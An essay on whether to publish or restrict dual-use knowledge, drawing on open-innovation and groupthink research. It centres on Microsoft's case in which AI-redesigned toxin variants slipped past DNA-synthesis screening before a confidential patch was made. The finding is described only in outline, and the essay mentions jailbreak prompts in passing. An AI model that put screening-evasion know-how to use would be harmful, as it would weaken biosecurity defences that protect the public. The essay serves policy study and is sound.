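# Sharing or Restricting Dual-Use Technical Knowledge: Open and Closed Innovation

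## What dual-use technical knowledge is and how it circulates

Dual-use knowledge is knowledge that can help people cause serious harm as well as do good or prevent harm. It includes parts of biology, chemistry, nuclear physics, computer security and artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers, companies and governments have argued for decades over whether to publish it, withhold it, or share it only with selected people.

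In the autumn of 2023, Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He, his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the biochemist David Baker used AI protein-design tools to produce altered versions of a known toxin, only on a computer. They sent the designs to four companies that make DNA to order and screen those orders for dangerous sequences. Virtually all of the designs passed the screening, according to *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. At the workshop, Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council, told Horvitz that he probably did not want to distribute the write-up.

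Publishing would have told every screening company about the gap, but also anyone who wanted to get an order past their screening. If Horvitz said nothing, the gap would stay open for the next person with the same tools. He first told only the people who could close it, and in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* he describes working confidentially with partners for ten months to fix it. He took the approach from computer security, where people who find an unknown flaw keep it quiet until a fix is in place.

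After the repair, the team still had to decide what to publish. Some of the government agencies and biosecurity experts Horvitz consulted wanted full transparency, so that others could reproduce the work and build on it, while some wanted restraint. The Tech reported that the journal *Science* rejected the first manuscript because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. *Science* published the paper in October 2025, after the team had arranged for a nonprofit to hold the sensitive data and code and decide who could see them. Nobody made any of the proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many of the altered sequences would have been toxic.

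### Three kinds of dual-use knowledge

It helps to separate three kinds of technical knowledge: how to build a dangerous capability, where an existing system is weak, and how to make a system safer. In AI research, a training method that makes a model much better at breaking into computers is an example of the first. A prompt that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse is an example of the second. The third includes techniques for training the model to keep refusing such requests, or for catching misuse as it happens.

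A single paper can contain all three, as Horvitz's does. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues (2025) worked with a way of redesigning proteins of concern (a capability), showed that screening software missed the results (a weakness) and developed patches that caught most of them (a safety measure). An editor could not publish only the safety measure, because showing that a patch works requires a set of sequences that the software used to miss, and an attacker would want the same set. A clear description of the patch also reveals the weakness, which matters until every company has installed the patch.

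Sometimes a single fact has both uses. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity on the company's AI models, told a reporter that the information people use to create a bioweapon also goes into creating an antidote or a vaccine. Her remark appeared in the Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an account of how AI companies are preparing for biological misuse. Dividing a paper into parts doesn't help in such cases, because an explanation of how a toxin damages a cell gives the same information to a vaccine designer and a poisoner.

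### What people can release, and to whom

*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) divides the decision about how to publish research into content (what is released), timing (when it is released) and distribution (who receives it). An AI project's content has several layers, and the amount of work left for the recipient depends on which layers are released.

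| Layer | What the recipient gets | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | The news that something is possible, and roughly how | A worked-out method, data, computing power, skilled people |
| Detailed results | Measurements, settings, an account of what failed | Code, data, computing power |
| Data | The examples that the researchers used to train or test a model | A training method and computing power |
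| Code | The instructions for training or running the model | Data and computing power, or the trained weights |
| Trained model weights | The numbers that the model learned in training, ready to run and modify | Suitable hardware and some skill |
| Finished tool | A working system | Often no more than an account |

Access to one layer does not always bring access to the others. A company can run a finished AI tool on its own computers and let the public use it over the internet without releasing the model's weights. Because the company keeps possession of the model, it can watch for abuse and close accounts. If it releases the weights, people who download them gain privacy and independence from the company, but the company can no longer moderate what they do with the model, and it cannot recall the copies.

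The audience is a separate choice, since the same file can go to the public, to vetted users, to a handful of colleagues or to nobody. The Irish Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run "trusted access" programmes, in which they vet the people who ask for advanced capabilities. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has similarly proposed that if a biological AI model adds to biosecurity risks, its developers should admit only users whose credentials they have checked. Letting people use a system under set conditions without giving them its components is called structured access.

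Horvitz's team sorted its material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to sensitive technical data to critical software. A reader who wants more than the published paper has to give a name, an affiliation and a purpose. Microsoft also describes provisions for declassifying material once the risk subsides.

Research can be more or less open in its content, timing and distribution, and very little is fully open or fully closed in all three. This was already true of AI research when hardly anyone in the field worried about misuse. Whittlestone and Ovadya observed in 2019 that few researchers or laboratories always published systems that others could run, and that they often left out the models, data and source code needed for straightforward replication. The reasons were often practical or commercial. So a proposal to withhold something for safety usually adds a reason to those researchers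 already act on, rather than ending a practice of releasing everything.

### What people mean by "open"

The word itself causes some of the confusion. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, set out to learn what scholars mean by it. They collected the abstracts of articles with "open" or "openness" in the title from 1980 to 2024, which left 224,123 records after cleaning, and used software to sort these into 80 topics. From the topics they drew 98 distinct concepts of openness, among them open science, open markets, open surgery and open fractures. They then looked up at least five formal definitions of each and grouped what they found under three themes:

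- Interactivity covers exchange between inside and outside: whether outsiders can get at a thing, inspect it, pass it on, reuse it or help to make it.
- Freedom covers the removal of obstacles, controls and boundaries. It includes the uncomfortable sense in which an open thing leaks or lies exposed.
- Inclusiveness covers fairness, diversity and democratic participation.

Counting how academics use the word "open" shows why two people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is open, though it cannot settle what an AI company ought to release. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 with downloadable weights, under a licence that ruled out certain uses, and did not publish the training data. Access to the weights is fairly open, freedom of use is less so, and outsiders get little help if they want to inspect how Meta made the model. The Open Source Initiative, which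 maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires the code, the parameters and information about the data, but critics complained that it does not require the data itself. Paris and colleagues conclude that a choice between open and closed is too crude for AI systems because they have so many separable parts.

Their survey also shows which features raise concern about misuse. Strangers who can access and reuse a model without asking permission can improve it, but they can also remove its safeguards. Inclusiveness need not carry this risk, because a developer could involve a wide range of people in decisions about a model without giving any of them the model itself.

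### Open and closed innovation

Management scholars use "open" in another sense. Henry Chesbrough, of the University of California, Berkeley, popularised the term "open innovation" with a 2003 book of that title. He contrasted it with closed innovation, in which a company develops technology with its own knowledge and keeps the results to itself until it has a product to sell. In open innovation, the company deliberately lets knowledge in or out. Knowledge inflow is what an organisation learns from outsiders, and knowledge outflow is what outsiders learn from it.

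Chesbrough and Bogers (2014), in *Explicating Open Innovation*, trace open innovation to an older problem in economics. A firm that pays for research cannot foresee all the results or capture all the value, and some of it spills over to others. From the late 1950s on, economists including Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow drew attention to these spillovers, and Arrow reasoned that they lead private firms to invest less in research than would be best for society. Economists mostly treated spillovers as an unmanageable cost. Chesbrough proposed that a firm can manage them by deliberately searching for outside ideas and by setting up channels through which ideas it does not use itself reach somebody who will. Chesbrough and Bogers call the inward flow "outside-in", the outward flow "inside-out", and a combination of the two "coupled".

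Two features of this definition matter for dual-use knowledge. The flows must be purposive, which excludes leaks and theft, and they can be pecuniary, meaning money may change hands. A firm that licenses a patent to one partner for a fee is practising open innovation, though it may have told the public nothing new. Evidence that open innovation pays therefore does not by itself show that publishing pays.

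Firms that practise open innovation can take in more knowledge than they release. Chesbrough and Brunswicker (2013), in *Managing Open Innovation in Large Firms*, surveyed companies in Europe and the United States with annual sales above 250 million dollars. Of the firms that answered, 78 percent said they practised open innovation. On average, 35 percent of their projects drew on an outside contribution, while only about 8 percent sent anything out. Most of that 8 percent was probably not free publication, since executives rated joint ventures and the sale of market-ready products as the most important outbound activities and ranked donations to the commons near the bottom. The firms also took in more freely revealed information than they gave away, making them what the survey called "net takers".

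The exact percentages may not be representative, because only 125 of the more than 2,840 firms contacted gave usable answers, and firms interested in open innovation may have been more likely to reply. The direction of the result is better supported. *The adoption of open innovation in large firms* (Brunswicker and Chesbrough, 2018) reports a follow-up survey that again found that large firms took in more knowledge than they shared, partly because they worried about protecting their intellectual property once knowledge left the firm. The research that Chesbrough and Bogers reviewed also concerns inflow more than outflow.

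In the same way, an AI company could read everything its rivals and the universities publish, hire university graduates, and publish nothing. Its staff would be well informed, but the company would give no information to outsiders who wanted to check its work or defend against what it had built.

### Norms, laws and secrets

A publication norm is a shared expectation in a field about what to publish, when, in what detail and for whom. Editors, reviewers, funders and colleagues uphold it, mostly through acceptance, rejection and reputation. When *Science* turned down Horvitz's vague manuscript, its editors were applying the norm that readers must be able to reproduce a result. By accepting his tiers, they made an exception that he hopes will become a template.

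In AI the norm has leaned towards openness. Researchers protested when the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* launched behind a paywall, and leading conferences began to demand code and data. But the norm is not settled. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that the 2018 Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI includes both a principle that AI research should remain open to all and a principle that it is prudent to restrict publication where misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety.

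A scientist who ignores a norm may lose the respect of colleagues, but a law or other binding rule is set by an authority that can punish a breach. The US government issued such a rule for biology in July 2026. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the preparedness office of the US health department, bars federal money for experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026), a legal summary, lists the penalties, which include loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility for it. The funding ban applies to the research itself, before there are any results to publish.

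A trade secret is information that a firm keeps to itself because secrecy gives it commercial value. The law protects the firm against people who steal or improperly disclose the secret, but the firm may disclose it whenever it likes. Under state classification, officials make that decision. If they judge that disclosure would damage national security, they limit access to people with clearance and can prosecute those who pass the material on. Outsiders may not be able to tell why a paper was withheld, so a company with a commercial reason for silence can cite public safety instead. Whittlestone and Ovadya want established procedures for publication decisions partly to prevent this.

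People deciding what to do with dual-use knowledge tend towards one of three positions. Advocates of sharing hold that researchers should publish by default, because more people will then use the knowledge to find faults, build defences and make further discoveries. Advocates of withholding hold that some true information is so dangerous to spread (an "information hazard") that those who have it should keep it to themselves. Advocates of selective access hold that the knowledge should go to people who can do good with it, on conditions that keep it from those who would do harm.

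## The case for sharing: what innovation research says about outside knowledge

The argument for publishing by default begins with the claim that useful knowledge is scattered. An organisation employs only a few of the people who know something relevant to its problems, and it often cannot tell in advance who the others are. If it keeps its problems and findings to itself, outsiders who could solve the problems or improve the findings never hear about them. Advocates of sharing add that specialists tend to approach problems the way their field taught them, so someone from another field may see a solution they missed.

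In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a reliable method of finding longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, the chief scientific adviser to the board that judged the entries, asserted that only astronomy could provide one. John Harrison, an unknown carpenter and clockmaker from Yorkshire, found the practical solution by building a sufficiently accurate clock. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, treat this as an early case of "broadcast search", in which the holder of a problem describes it openly and lets anyone attempt it. One success does not show how often this works, since people rarely retell stories of prizes that nobody won, so management researchers have looked for the same pattern across many firms and problems.

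### Using other people's knowledge

Publishing a finding does not ensure that anyone can use it. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called the ability to recognise, understand and use outside knowledge "absorptive capacity". In articles published in 1989 and 1990, they argued that a firm's research and development (R&D) both produces new knowledge and keeps the firm able to follow and exploit what others discover. On this view, a company that closed its laboratory to rely on published research would lose the people who could understand that research.

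Absorptive capacity also matters for dual-use knowledge. Even with a full description of the gap that Horvitz's team found, a small DNA manufacturer with no expert in protein design might be unable to close it, and an untrained attacker might be unable to exploit it.

People who can understand an outside idea may still not want it. In 1982 Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen described the "not invented here" syndrome, in which a project group with stable membership comes to believe that it "possesses a monopoly of knowledge in its field". The group then rejects ideas from outsiders, and its work suffers.

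Absorptive capacity and the "not invented here" syndrome lead to opposite predictions about firms that do a lot of research. These firms should gain the most from outside knowledge if their ability to understand it matters more, but less if their own experts' resistance to it matters more. Laursen and Salter (2006) tested these predictions as part of *Open for Innovation*, their study of how British firms search for ideas.

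### How many outside sources help

Laursen and Salter used the answers of 2,707 manufacturing firms to a postal survey that the UK's statistical office ran in 2001. The survey had a response rate of 41.7 percent. Each firm rated how much it used 16 outside sources of knowledge, including suppliers, customers, competitors, universities, trade fairs and technical standards. Laursen and Salter defined a firm's "breadth" as the number of sources it used at all and its "depth" as the number it used heavily. The average firm used about seven sources and relied heavily on one.

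Laursen and Salter measured innovation by the share of a firm's sales that came from new products. They counted products new to the world market, products new only to the firm, and significantly improved products separately. Products new to the world brought in 2.8 percent of sales on average, and 2,307 of the firms had no such sales. Laursen and Salter used a Tobit model, a statistical model designed for data with many zeros, and put the sales share on a logarithmic scale. They adjusted for the firm's size, industry, R&D spending, market and several other characteristics.

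For products new to the world, the estimated contribution of breadth (B) was

0.549 × B − 0.024 × B²

The first term raises predicted innovation with every source, while the second takes away more and more as the number of sources grows. On the model's scale, the first source adds 0.525, the eighth adds 0.189 and the twelfth subtracts 0.003. The curve peaks where its slope, 0.549 − (2 × 0.024 × B), equals zero:

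B = 0.549 / (2 × 0.024) ≈ 11.4

Predicted innovation is highest at about 11 of the 16 sources. For depth, the number of sources used heavily, the coefficients were 0.370 on the linear term and −0.057 on the squared term, which put the peak at 0.370 / (2 × 0.057) ≈ 3.2, or about three sources.

Laursen and Salter had expected such a curve because searching takes time and attention. A firm with too many incoming ideas may be unable to sort them, receive good ones at the wrong moment, or take none seriously enough to develop. But a formula with a negative squared term has to bend downwards somewhere, even if the firms' results don't. To check the result without the formula, they grouped firms by the number of sources used and compared each group with the firms that used 9 to 14.

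| Outside sources used | Estimated difference from firms using 9 to 14 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.789 | Yes |
| 1 to 4 | −0.604 | No |
| 5 to 8 | −0.088 | No |
| 15 or 16 | +0.166 | No |

Firms that used nearly every source did no worse than firms near the supposed peak. Laursen and Salter concluded that breadth has decreasing returns, but they detected no negative returns. They did find a penalty for depth, but only among firms that relied heavily on nine or more sources, and only at the weak 10 percent significance level.

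The grouped results also show the clearest difference between firms that used no outside source and firms that used at least one. Part of that difference may have little to do with openness. Adding up the firms with any sales in each of the three product categories gives at most 1,665, so at least a thousand firms in the sample had no new or improved products. A firm that isn't planning a new product has no reason to consult anyone about one. The adjustment for R&D spending removes some of this problem but probably not all, because many firms develop products without a research budget.

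The best pattern of search also depended on how new the product was. Breadth had a larger coefficient for improved products (0.795) than for products new to the world (0.549). Depth mattered for products new to the world but had no detectable effect on improved ones. Laursen and Salter argue that only a few people understand a technology when it is young, so innovators have to work closely with them. Once the technology matures, many suppliers and users know something useful about it.

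The result for research-heavy firms contradicted Cohen and Levinthal's prediction. The more a firm spent on R&D relative to its sales, the less it gained from both breadth and depth. Laursen and Salter thought the "not invented here" syndrome was a likely reason, and added that a firm with many ideas of its own has less attention left for other people's. The survey does not show whether such firms have less to gain from outsiders or are worse at listening to them. If the same pattern holds in AI, the companies with the largest research staffs would lose little by staying closed under the first explanation, but would lose a lot without noticing under the second.

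### Solutions from outsiders

Jeppesen and Lakhani studied what outsiders contribute more directly than a count of sources can, using records from InnoCentive, a company that grew out of the drug maker Eli Lilly. InnoCentive posts scientific problems for other firms and offers a cash prize for a solution. The records covered 166 problems from 26 firms in 10 countries, with an average prize of just under $30,000. In most cases the firm's own scientists had already tried to solve the problem, sometimes for several years.

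InnoCentive sent the problems to a network that grew to 80,000 people during the study. Of these, 14,659 downloaded at least one full problem statement and 993 submitted at least one solution. The firms declared 49 of the 166 problems solved, or 29.5 percent. That is an impressive rate for problems their own staff had failed to solve, though nobody knows how many the firms would have solved alone with more time and money. The solved problems drew 16.8 submissions on average, against 7.0 for the unsolved ones. This fits the idea that involving more outsiders raises the chance that one of them has the answer, but easier problems may also attract more people.

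To find out who won, Jeppesen and Lakhani then surveyed the people who had submitted solutions and got 320 complete answers, 39 from winners. Respondents rated on a seven-point scale how far the problem lay from their own field. Each additional point of distance raised the odds of winning by 3.3 percent, after adjustment for hours spent and for the kinds of people who choose to enter. Women were also more likely to win than men. Jeppesen and Lakhani had predicted this, reasoning that the scientific establishment has often kept women at its edges, where they may develop different approaches.

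Both estimates rest on small numbers. The 3.3 percent is only about twice its standard error, and the effect of distance was no longer significant at conventional levels when Jeppesen and Lakhani removed the entries by teams. Only seven of the 39 winners in the survey were women. Outsiders to a field seem to have won about as readily as insiders, and perhaps more so, but the data are too limited to put a reliable figure on their advantage. Even that is surprising, since one would expect a chemist to do better than a biologist on a chemistry problem.

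Jeppesen and Lakhani explain this by arguing that a problem's difficulty depends on how a person represents it. They borrow an example from the social scientist Scott Page. In ordinary x and y coordinates, a circle of radius 5 around the origin has the equation x² + y² = 25. In polar coordinates, which locate a point by its distance and angle from the centre, the same circle is just r = 5. A rectangle, however, is easier to describe in x and y coordinates. Someone who knows only one system will therefore struggle with some shapes that are trivial for someone who knows the other. Similarly, a physicist solved a stubborn chemical engineering problem by applying principles of electromagnetism.

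Of the outside solvers surveyed, 65 percent had a doctorate. Among the winners, 72.5 percent said they had based their entry partly or fully on a solution that they or someone else had already developed. Much of the knowledge the firms lacked therefore already existed, but the firms had not known where to look. This is perhaps the study's best evidence that useful knowledge is scattered.

Besides helping a technology's owner solve problems, sharing can let outsiders build on the technology. In *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation*, Kevin Boudreau (2010) studied this with data from 1990 to 2004 on 21 handheld computing systems, the forerunners of the smartphone. He compared two ways an owner can open such a system: granting other firms access so that they can develop devices for it, and giving up some control over the system itself. Granting independent hardware makers more access accelerated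 the development of new devices up to fivefold. The size of the effect depended on how much access the owner granted and how it carried out the policy.

The fivefold figure is the top of the range, and counting new devices doesn't measure how good or safe they were. Boudreau also reports in *Does Opening a Platform Stimulate Innovation* that openness did not help systemic innovations, which require changes to several parts of a product at once and benefited from tight, integrated control. His later study of how executives in the industry set platform boundaries, *Platform Boundary Choices & Governance* (2017), found that most of the successful owners opened their systems to outside developers while continuing to coordinate the whole. For AI models, this is more like letting outside developers build on a model through an online service than releasing its weights.

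### How far to trust the associations

Most of this research compares different firms at one point in time, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Talking to more suppliers and universities may help a firm innovate, but a firm with a promising product may also talk to more of them because it needs parts, tests and customers. Laursen and Salter called their reliance on a single period "a severe limitation". A study that followed the same firms for years could at least show whether the wider search came before the new products.

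The answer may also depend on which other firm characteristics a researcher adjusts for, since nobody knows everything that makes a firm innovative. *Inbound Open Innovation and Innovation Performance* (Ebersberger, Galia and colleagues, 2021) re-examines the literature to address this problem, using surveys from France, Germany and the United Kingdom. It applies Bayesian model averaging, which combines the results of many possible models so that the conclusion does not depend on one researcher's choice of variables.

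*Assessing the breadth of open innovation* also criticizes the measures of openness, arguing that breadth and depth leave out much of a firm's innovation process, which makes results based on them hard to validate. A firm gets one point for using universities whether it reads an occasional report or employs many academics as consultants.

The benefit also seems to depend on who the outsiders are. A survey of companies in German-speaking countries, *The impact of outside-in open innovation on innovation performance*, linked openness towards customers, suppliers and universities to better performance, but openness towards companies in other sectors to worse performance. This seems to conflict with the success of InnoCentive's outsiders. One possible reason for the difference is that a partnership with a company from an unrelated industry takes up staff time whether or not it produces anything,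 while a contest entry from a distant field takes only the time needed to judge it.

In a later overview of the field, Laursen and Salter themselves discuss problems with the research's robustness, validity, reliability and identification of causes. The general claim that outside knowledge helps innovation is probably right, because researchers using different data have found benefits and there are plausible reasons to expect them. The specific figures, such as 11 sources or a fivefold acceleration, are much less certain and may not hold outside the industries studied.

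### The paradox of openness

Firms that look for outside knowledge usually have to reveal some of their own. A supplier cannot design a component without knowing what it is for, and a university cannot help with a problem the firm refuses to describe. Revealing is risky because, as the economist Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962, buyers will not pay for an idea until they know what it is, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

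In *The paradox of openness*, Laursen and Salter (2014) describe this difficulty in general terms: creating innovations often requires openness, while making money from them requires protection. They examined how firms handle it using a later British survey, from 2005, with a 58 percent response rate. Their sample was 2,931 manufacturers that reported past or current innovative activity. They scored each firm from 0 to 18 on how much importance it gave to six means of protection: patents, registered designs, trademarks, secrecy, getting to market first, and making a product too complex to copy easily. They then counted how many of six types of outside organisation the firm drew on for ideas, and how many it formally collaborated with.

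Firms that cared more about protection were also more open. Those with a protection score of 0 drew on an average of 1.3 of the six types and formally collaborated with 0.2. At a score of 9, the averages were 2.7 and 1.1. At the maximum score of 18, firms drew on an average of 3.8 types but formally collaborated with 1.2, fewer than the 1.8 for firms that scored 16.

The earlier calculation leads to the same conclusion when applied to the 2014 estimates. For formal collaboration, the coefficients were 0.215 and −0.008, so the curve peaks at 0.215 / (2 × 0.008), or about 13 on the 18-point scale. For the search for ideas, they were 0.142 and −0.003, which would put the peak at about 24, beyond the end of the scale. So firms with stronger protection kept drawing on more sources, though the increases got smaller, while formal collaboration levelled off. The collaboration curve falls only gradually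 after its peak, and Laursen and Salter do not firmly claim that it turns negative.

Laursen and Salter suggest that protection lets a firm talk to others with less fear of theft and may signal that the firm has something worth learning, but that too much of it puts partners off. Many large firms require employees to get permission from the legal department before dealing with outsiders, and negotiations over ownership can prevent a collaboration from starting. The survey cannot show whether protection makes firms willing to open up or whether openness gives them more to protect, and Laursen and Salter say they make no strong claim about causes.

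The firms that innovation researchers call open seldom publish everything. Many disclose some of their knowledge and guard the rest, a practice known as selective revealing. Advocates of unrestricted publication who cite this research are therefore relying on evidence from firms that mostly kept some knowledge secret.

### Dangerous knowledge

All of these studies measure innovative or commercial success, and none measures harm to other people. A firm whose new product sold well counts as a success in Laursen and Salter's data even if criminals were among the buyers. This omission matters little for furniture or packaging, but for a method of altering toxins, harm to third parties may be the largest effect, and sales figures cannot show whether the benefits outweigh it.

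Laursen and Salter's findings are also hard to apply to dual-use research because they measured the knowledge firms took in, while the dispute is mostly about what researchers give out. The firms also relied more on suppliers and customers than on publications. In the 2001 survey, 15 percent made heavy use of suppliers and 16 percent of customers, but only 4 percent made heavy use of the technical press and databases and 2 percent of universities. Much of the exchange was private, between parties who did business with each other.

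Advocates of sharing have a good answer to part of this. Organisations can only take in outside knowledge that others release, so a field in which nobody shared would soon have none left to use. A company that uses published research without adding to it depends on others to publish. Somebody therefore has to release knowledge, but it remains open whether they have to include dangerous details or make it public.

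Broadcast search is closer to publication, but InnoCentive made little public. Anyone in its network could read a short abstract of the problem, but had to accept terms that included confidentiality to see the details. The winner transferred the rights to the solution to the firm, and the solution could remain secret. Jeppesen and Lakhani qualify their claim accordingly, saying they show the value of openness "at least narrowly defined by disclosing problems".

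With dual-use knowledge, even disclosing the problem can be dangerous. A chemical company that advertised its need for a better enzyme stabiliser would give competitors a commercial hint. But Horvitz could not have usefully described his problem to 80,000 strangers without revealing the weakness he wanted to repair.

Adding participants also raises the risk of misuse when some of them may be hostile. A contest works because the sponsor can ignore a thousand bad entries and use one good one. Similarly, one reader who carries out an attack does harm even if a thousand others are harmless. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each reader independently has a 1 in 100 chance of finding a solution and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm with the knowledge. With n readers, the chance of at least one solution is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and the chance of at least one harmful use is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

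| Readers | Chance of at least one solution | Chance of at least one harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

In this example, nearly all the benefit comes from the first thousand readers and nearly all the risk from the next nine thousand. The balance would be different if attackers already had the knowledge, since additional readers would then add little danger. Additional readers would also stay useful for longer in a field that needs a long series of improvements rather than a single solution. Still, the advantage of large numbers, which is the main argument for openness in a market, is not enough by itself to decide whether dangerous knowledge should be shared.

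The best reply to these objections is that protective methods are innovations too. Developing a vaccine, a software patch or a way to detect misuse means solving a problem, and the people responsible may have run out of ideas. Jeppesen and Lakhani's explanation does not require the solution to be a commercial product. If secrecy keeps out an outside physicist who would have solved the problem, people remain exposed to a preventable attack. Harm to third parties is then a reason against withholding knowledge as well as against sharing it.

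The reply is stronger for protective methods than for products. A company can still profit from an invention it keeps to itself, but a safety method kept secret protects only that company's users. If one AI company found a reliable way to catch people using its model to plan an attack, and kept it secret, the attackers could move to a rival's model. The commercial half of the paradox, that innovators need protection in order to benefit, largely disappears for a method meant to be adopted everywhere. Some of it remains because the company still has to pay for the research and may see safety as a selling point.

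How much the reply supports publication depends on whether researchers can describe the defence without giving away the attack. They often can when the defence is a general technique, such as a way of training models to refuse harmful requests. It is harder when details of the defence reveal the attack, as with the screening patch. Horvitz's team used outside knowledge to develop that patch, but only from partners it told in confidence. This limited the danger, but it also meant that only people the team already knew to be relevant could help, which would have excluded someone like Harrison.

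## The case against closed teams: groupthink and isolation

Opponents of closed research argue that a closed team misses solutions outsiders might have offered and also tends to misjudge how dangerous its own work is, because nobody outside can point out its mistakes. The argument usually relies on groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis introduced in 1971 to describe how members of a group can want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically.

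### Janis's model and the Bay of Pigs

On 17 April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) landed at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days and captured more than 1,100. President John F. Kennedy and his advisers had discussed the plan for weeks, and the psychologist Irving Janis wanted to know how such able people could have approved it. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he compared the decision with other American failures, including the escalation of the Vietnam War, and with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

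Aldag and Fuller (1993) explain in *Beyond Fiasco* that Janis arranged his findings into a causal chain. Certain conditions make a group seek agreement too eagerly, which produces recognisable symptoms. These symptoms lead to defects in how the group decides, and the defects make a good outcome less likely.

| Step | What Janis described | At the Bay of Pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | A close-knit group of similar people, cut off from outsiders, with a leader who promotes one option and no set method for comparing options; stress, and little hope of a better plan | A confident new administration inherited a CIA plan, kept it from most of the government's own Cuba specialists, and had a trained force waiting for a decision |
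| Symptoms | Illusions of invulnerability and unanimity, belief in the group's own morality, explaining away warnings, stereotypes of opponents, pressure on dissenters, self-censorship, and "mindguards" who shield the group from unwelcome information | The adviser Arthur Schlesinger opposed the plan in writing but kept quiet in the meetings, and the president's brother Robert told him not to press his doubts |
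| Defects | Few alternatives or objectives considered, no second look at the chosen plan or the rejected ones, a poor search for information, biased use of it, and no contingency plans | If the landing failed, the exiles were supposed to escape to mountains about 80 miles away, on the far side of a swamp |

Janis thought that cohesion, roughly the members' attachment to the group, was necessary for groupthink but not enough to cause it. The other conditions determined whether a cohesive group would develop groupthink.

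At the Bay of Pigs, the group's isolation came largely from secrecy. Roger Hilsman, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, asked to have his Cuba experts examine the plan. Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused because the planners were restricting who could know about it. The secrecy kept out critics more effectively than it hid the plan from Castro, who expected an attack. Newspapers had already reported on the exiles' training camp in Guatemala.

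People who apply Janis's model to dual-use research argue that a secret project creates several of the conditions for groupthink at once. The team cuts itself off from outsiders. Its members may think alike because the team recruits people it trusts. They have put years into the work, and anyone with doubts cannot seek support outside the team. Such a team is likely to overrate its safeguards and explain away warnings. If this is right, openness makes research safer even when outsiders invent nothing with the knowledge.

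### What the experiments found

Groupthink is well known, but relatively few empirical studies have tested it. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) reports fewer than two dozen in the quarter century after Janis proposed the theory. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews the case studies and 11 laboratory studies.

In one of the earliest experiments on groupthink, Flowers (1977) asked groups of four students to deal with a crisis at a school. Some groups were friends and others were strangers. Flowers trained some leaders to push for their own solution and others to invite discussion, and gave each member some facts that the others lacked. Groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and mentioned fewer of the facts. Whether the members were friends made no difference, although Janis considered cohesion the most important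 condition for groupthink. Flowers did not measure the quality of the decisions.

The effect of directive leaders is the best supported part of the model. Four of the laboratory studies in Esser's review found this effect, and a fifth gave mixed results. Aldag and Fuller point out that the effect is almost true by definition, since a leader who discourages other options will hear fewer of them.

Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues measured the quality of group decisions in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992). They divided 180 students into 60 groups of three and asked each group how to fix a car-parts assembly line where work kept piling up in front of an ageing worker. They scored each solution from 1 to 7. Hiring more workers, which the instructions ruled out, earned 1 point, while rotating the workers every hour earned 7.

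To create cohesion, the experimenters gave half of the groups name tags with a team name and had the members list what they had in common. The other groups listed their differences. To create a threat, they pointed a video camera at half of the groups and told them that recordings of badly functioning groups would be used in training courses. The average scores were:

| | High threat | Low threat |
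|---|---|---|
| High cohesion | 2.39 | 3.40 |
| Low cohesion | 3.87 | 2.32 |

Groups that were both cohesive and under threat did badly, as Janis would have predicted, but groups that were neither did just as badly. The difference between 2.39 and 3.40 was not statistically significant. Members of cohesive groups also reported less self-censorship than members of other groups, the opposite of what Janis expected. The groups did not differ in how many alternatives their members remembered considering.

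Turner and colleagues then ran a similar experiment with 41 cohesive groups. Groups under threat scored 2.17, and groups without a threat scored 3.66. Other groups faced the threat while background music played, and the experimenters told them the music would probably hurt their performance. These groups scored 3.68, though the music had made no difference in a pretest. Turner and colleagues concluded that threatened groups try to protect a good image of themselves, and that having an excuse for failure frees them to work on the problem.

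These experiments are evidence that close-knit groups under threat can make worse decisions. They are weaker evidence about secrecy, because Turner and colleagues did not vary whether a group could consult outsiders.

The rest of the evidence mostly counts against Janis's groupthink model. Turner and Pratkanis found that experiments rarely produce the full pattern he described and that few show worse decisions. Aldag and Fuller knew of no study that had tested the whole model or whose results all agreed with it. In 2000, Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the model's predictions in a role-playing experiment. Aldag (2022) reports in *Groupthink* that two predictions held and seven came out significantly in the opposite direction.

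### Isolation itself

The argument against secrecy depends on isolation being harmful, whatever the effect of cohesion, but researchers have hardly tested this. Esser found one laboratory study of insulation, by Moorhead and Montanari (1986), in which teams of business students competed in a management simulation and answered questionnaires about how they had worked together. The more insulated teams considered fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions, as Janis's model predicts, but they also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often, which it does not.

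Moorhead and Montanari measured how insulated each team was instead of assigning some teams to work alone. A team that was losing may have withdrawn from the others, in which case the poor decisions came before the isolation. An experiment that randomly cut some teams off from advice would avoid this problem, but Esser's review describes no such experiment.

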